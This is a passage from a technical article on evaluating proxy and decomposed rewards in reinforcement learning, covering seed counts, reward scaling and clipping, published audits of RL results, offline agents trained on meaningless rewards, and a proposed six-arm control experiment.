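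Training new agents on the winning reward removes this bias. The correction can be large. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) chose settings with two runs and then tested them with ten new ones, and in one case the average fell from 101.1 to 58.8. Henderson and colleagues list two papers whose researchers skipped this step and reported only the best few of their runs.

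The length of the experiment can also favour one agent. Patterson and colleagues note that shortening Atari experiments dramatically changes the ranking of algorithms, possibly because short tests suit agents that learn aggressively. If a baseline is still improving when training stops, it may only be slower to learn.

The choice of tasks is the last of these hidden advantages. In Henderson and colleagues' tests, the algorithm DDPG averaged 5,037 on HalfCheetah against 1,255 for TRPO, but 1,582 against 3,072 on Walker2d. A paper that showed only HalfCheetah would have wrongly suggested that DDPG was better in general. Even a proxy that is exactly as good as the true reward has a 22% chance of a "significant" win on at least one of ten independent tasks at the usual 5% level. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends correcting for the number of comparisons. The simplest method, the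 Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by ten, so a win on any one task needs stronger evidence to count as significant.

### Reward scale and clipping

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, but it changes the size of the values that a neural network has to learn, and so the size of its updates. Henderson and colleagues found that DDPG failed to learn HalfCheetah when they multiplied the rewards by less than 0.01. The effect varied with the task and the network's design, so they recommend tuning the reward scale whenever DDPG serves as a baseline.

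They also name HumanoidStandup, where rewards can reach the millions, as a task whose reward scale may never have been tuned. Qu and colleagues discuss LaRe's win on this task, using TD3, a successor to DDPG. LaRe's credits should be about as large as the true rewards, because the credit model learns to match the same totals. But if the software rescaled the totals first, only LaRe's agent would have benefited.

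*ANS* (2018) reports that a suitable reward scale can make an unlearnable task learnable. In *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), an agent learned to adjust a setting of a search algorithm while the algorithm ran. Scaling the reward by the size of the problem raised a measure of how often the agent found good policies from 0.05 to 0.29 on problems of size 100. The benefit faded on larger problems, and the best results came early in training, before performance became erratic.

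A fair baseline therefore needs its own normalisation. Dividing by the largest reward is not enough because, as *Return-based Scaling* (2021) explains, the right factor also depends on the discount and on how sparse the reward is. A reward of 1 at every step of an endless task gives a return of 100 with γ = 0.99 but only 10 with γ = 0.9. Dividing by the typical spread of the returns accounts for both the discount and sparsity. Subtracting the average reward is riskier, because in tasks where the agent can end the episode, it changes how much the agent gains by continuing.

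Clipping rewards changes the agent's goal. In Ms. Pac-Man, a dot is worth 10 points and a cherry 100, but *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that clipping turns both into 1. An agent choosing between two dots and a cherry then prefers the dots, although the cherry is worth five times as much as both together. The paper instead compresses the agent's value estimates with a function close to √(z + 1) − 1, which turns 10 into 2.3 and 100 into 9.0 and so keeps their order. Because clipped scores are themselves a proxy, beating a baseline trained on them, like the one in Zheng and colleagues' Atari tests, may not show that a proxy outperforms the true reward.

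### What five runs can show

Suppose five agents trained on a proxy average 10,000, and five trained on the true reward average 9,000. Each agent starts from a different random seed, the number that determines all the random choices in a run, and the standard deviation within each group is 1,500. The standard error of the difference is

√(1,500²/5 + 1,500²/5) ≈ 950.

With so few runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.3 standard errors either side of the difference of 1,000, from about −1,200 to 3,200, so the proxy could be much better than the true reward or somewhat worse. This much variation is not unusual. The interval for the proxy's own average would extend 19% either side of it, compared with 22% for five seeds in *CRAX* and about 90% for two. A narrow interval from very few runs can also mislead. On two *CRAX* tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the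 first few runs happened to agree.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% level, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / Δ)²

runs. For a difference of 1,000, that is 36 runs per group. Halving the difference quadruples the number.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) makes the same kind of calculation for reinforcement learning with language models, where its runs had a standard deviation of about five percentage points. Confirming a five-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, a three-point gain 44, and a two-point gain about 99. If VeriGate's results varied as much, confirming its 3.0-point lead over GRPO would take 44 seeds per method. Its average over six test sets probably varies less, but a lead of one or two points from a few runs is still weak evidence.

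Pairing runs by seed can reduce the number needed. If both agents use the same seed, they may face the same difficult starting positions, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared luck. If the scores in the example had a correlation of 0.9 across seeds, the interval would shrink to between about 170 and 1,830, which excludes zero. The reduction depends on the correlation, which may be much lower because two agents that learn from different rewards soon have different experiences.

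### What the audits found

Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and a statistical test found a significant difference (p = 0.0016). If the groups had been trained on different rewards, an experimenter would have reported a clear win for one of them. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) later described a method for choosing the number of runs in advance.

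For *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, which tests how well agents learn 26 games from two to three hours of play. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs and compared median scores across the games. Agarwal and colleagues repeatedly drew small samples from their 100 runs and found that comparing medians reliably takes about 50 to 100 runs. One published ranking of two algorithms may have put the worse one first.

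Some gains came from how researchers measured the score. The reported results for two methods, CURL and SUNRISE, took a maximum over several scores instead of the score at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues applied CURL's evaluation rule to an older algorithm, DER, its score rose far above the one reported for CURL. They also re-examined published results on six robot control tasks and found that most algorithms did not consistently outrank the ones they were said to improve on. In the published results on Procgen, a set of 16 games, several claimed improvements had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating the older method on a random game.

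Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting an interval for the overall score, calculated by resampling the runs of each task many times. They also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. For scores of 0, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 40, the ordinary mean is 8 and the interquartile mean is 4. The interquartile mean is less sensitive to a single lucky run than the ordinary mean, and it needs fewer runs than the median. But if a proxy helps mainly by preventing one run in five from failing completely, the interquartile mean will hide most of that benefit, so papers should also report the share of failed runs.

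Some researchers have adopted these methods. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) reports interquartile means with intervals computed by resampling, and *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) compares its agents over 50 paired seeds. *CRAX* uses 20 seeds for each baseline. Most comparisons between a proxy and the true reward still use three to five seeds.

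### Good policies from meaningless rewards

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of recordings, without letting it try anything new. Li and colleagues replaced the true rewards in these recordings with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. The table shows average scores over ten runs with the algorithm ATAC, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. Hopper is a one-legged robot that must move forward without falling.

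| Recordings | Score of the recorded behaviour | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one mediocre policy | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, many policies | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, mediocre and expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

In the first row, all three wrong rewards beat the true one. Part of the explanation is that offline algorithms treat any action missing from the recordings as if it would turn out badly, because the agent can't test it. The agent therefore learns to stay in familiar situations for as long as possible, which Li and colleagues call a "survival instinct".

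Hopper's recordings end when the robot falls, so staying in familiar situations means staying upright. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the algorithm assigns a value of −200 to anything outside the recordings. If every reward is zero, a policy that falls after 100 steps has a value of −200 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ −73, while one that stays up for 1,000 steps has a value close to 0. Staying up still has the higher value if every upright step earns a reward of −1, at −100 compared with about −137 for falling early.

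This works only if most ways of staying within the recordings are also good ways of doing the task. The second Hopper dataset comes from many policies, which offer more ways to stay upright without moving well. HalfCheetah's episodes all last 1,000 steps, however badly the robot runs, so their length doesn't indicate quality. In both cases, the agents needed the true reward to do well.

The comparison in the first row was also slightly uneven. Li and colleagues removed the recorded falls when they trained Hopper on wrong rewards. With the same change, the agent trained on the true reward scored 88.1, closer to the others but still lower. They also used the true score to tune the degree of pessimism separately for each reward, so even the zero-reward agent benefited indirectly from the true reward.

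If a proxy matches the true reward on the first dataset, that is very weak evidence for the proxy, because a reward of zero matches it too. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control. Agents that collect their own experience don't have this protection against wrong rewards, because they can reach situations where a wrong reward misleads them.

### Good policies from a misunderstood goal

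A learned reward can contain real information and still misrepresent the goal. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a neural network to predict the reward in a small grid world, where the true reward is 1 when the agent covers a goal square. The network instead learned to output 1 whenever no goal square was visible. The two rules agree in the original task because the agent hides the goal by standing on it. When the researchers deleted the goal from the picture, the network output a reward close to 1 even though there was no goal to cover.

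Michaud and colleagues then put a goal in both corners, so that one always remained visible. The network now gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 otherwise. Those values were wrong, but reaching a goal still got a higher reward than not reaching one, and agents trained on the network's rewards did almost as well as agents trained on the true ones. Michaud and colleagues point out that the learned reward would fail completely if the grid contained an object that removed the goals, because the agent would go to that object instead. A high score on the true reward in one environment shows that the proxy led to good behaviour there, but not that it captured the goal.

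The same study offers some evidence that agents do not benefit from having the true reward smoothed by a network. On two Atari games, the researchers fitted a network to the true reward at each step and trained agents on its output. These agents scored lower than agents trained on the true reward itself, with 141.9 against 360.3 in Breakout and 712 against 1,746 in Seaquest. However, the network had learned only from an expert's play, so its output may have been inaccurate for agents early in training.

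### A test with six arms

An experimenter could test whether decomposition itself helps by training six groups of agents that differ only in the suspected causes. The table shows the rewards each group would receive for the delivery robot's ramp run.

| Arm | Rewards in the example | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Dense truth | 2, −1, 0, 4 | The baseline for the strong claim |
| Normalised dense truth | 1, −0.5, 0, 2 | Reward scale |
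| Dense truth with features | 2, −1, 0, 4 | Knowledge built into the proxy |
| Delayed truth | 0, 0, 0, 5 | The benefit of having any feedback before the end |
| Proxy | 1, 1, 1, 2 | |
| Scrambled proxy | 1, 2, 1, 1 | Which step gets which credit |

In the third arm, the agent's networks also receive the credit model's extra inputs, a control missing from the LaRe experiments. If normalisation helped in the second arm, the third should use it too. The fourth arm's reward and the proxy should then be normalised in the same way, so that a difference in scale can't explain a difference in results.

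The scrambled proxy shuffles the credits among an episode's steps after the episode ends, which leaves their total and spread unchanged. The shuffled credits still carry some information, because steps in good episodes receive more on average than steps in bad ones. Over many shuffles, each step's average credit is an equal share of the episode's total, much as in IRCR. This arm therefore keeps the benefit of frequent feedback and removes only the credit model's estimate of which steps deserve more credit.

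All six arms need the same code, the same number of tuned settings and new seeds for the final runs. Training should continue until the curves level off, and any experience used to build the proxy should count towards its budget. The experimenter should choose the tasks and the main measure beforehand and report every task. The results would then point to different explanations:

| Result | Most likely meaning |
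|---|---|
| The proxy beats plain dense truth but ties with the normalised version | The gain came from reward scale |
| The proxy beats both but ties with dense truth plus features | The gain came from extra knowledge |
| The proxy beats delayed truth and ties with dense truth | Decomposition recovered lost feedback without improving on it |
| Delayed truth also beats dense truth | The dense reward is misleading the agent, perhaps because of discounting |
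| The proxy and the scrambled proxy tie, and both beat dense truth | Frequent or earlier reward helped, wherever the credit went |
| All six arms tie | The task cannot tell these rewards apart |
| The proxy beats all five other arms | The placement of the credits helped, as the strong claim requires |

The last result would not explain why the placement helped. Repeating the test with a higher discount factor would show how much of the gain came from giving rewards earlier. If the agent trained on decomposed feedback still did better, smoother rewards or better exploration would become more likely explanations.

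Claiming that two rewards are equally good takes as much evidence as claiming that one is better. The interval from −1,200 to 3,200 includes zero, but that isn't enough to establish a tie. The experimenter has to decide in advance how small a difference counts as a tie, perhaps 300 points, and run enough seeds that the whole interval falls between −300 and 300. In the earlier example, detecting a difference of 1,000 already takes 36 runs per arm, or 216 runs for each task, and confirming a tie would take several times more. That is feasible in simple simulators, since Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents for their study.

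For large language models, the true reward usually isn't available. When the ground truth is only a right or wrong final answer, there are also no true per-step rewards to test. Researchers can still run the scrambled control, shuffling a process reward model's scores among the steps of each answer. This would be a fairly easy way to learn whether training benefits from knowing which step was wrong, or only from having a second assessment of the whole answer.
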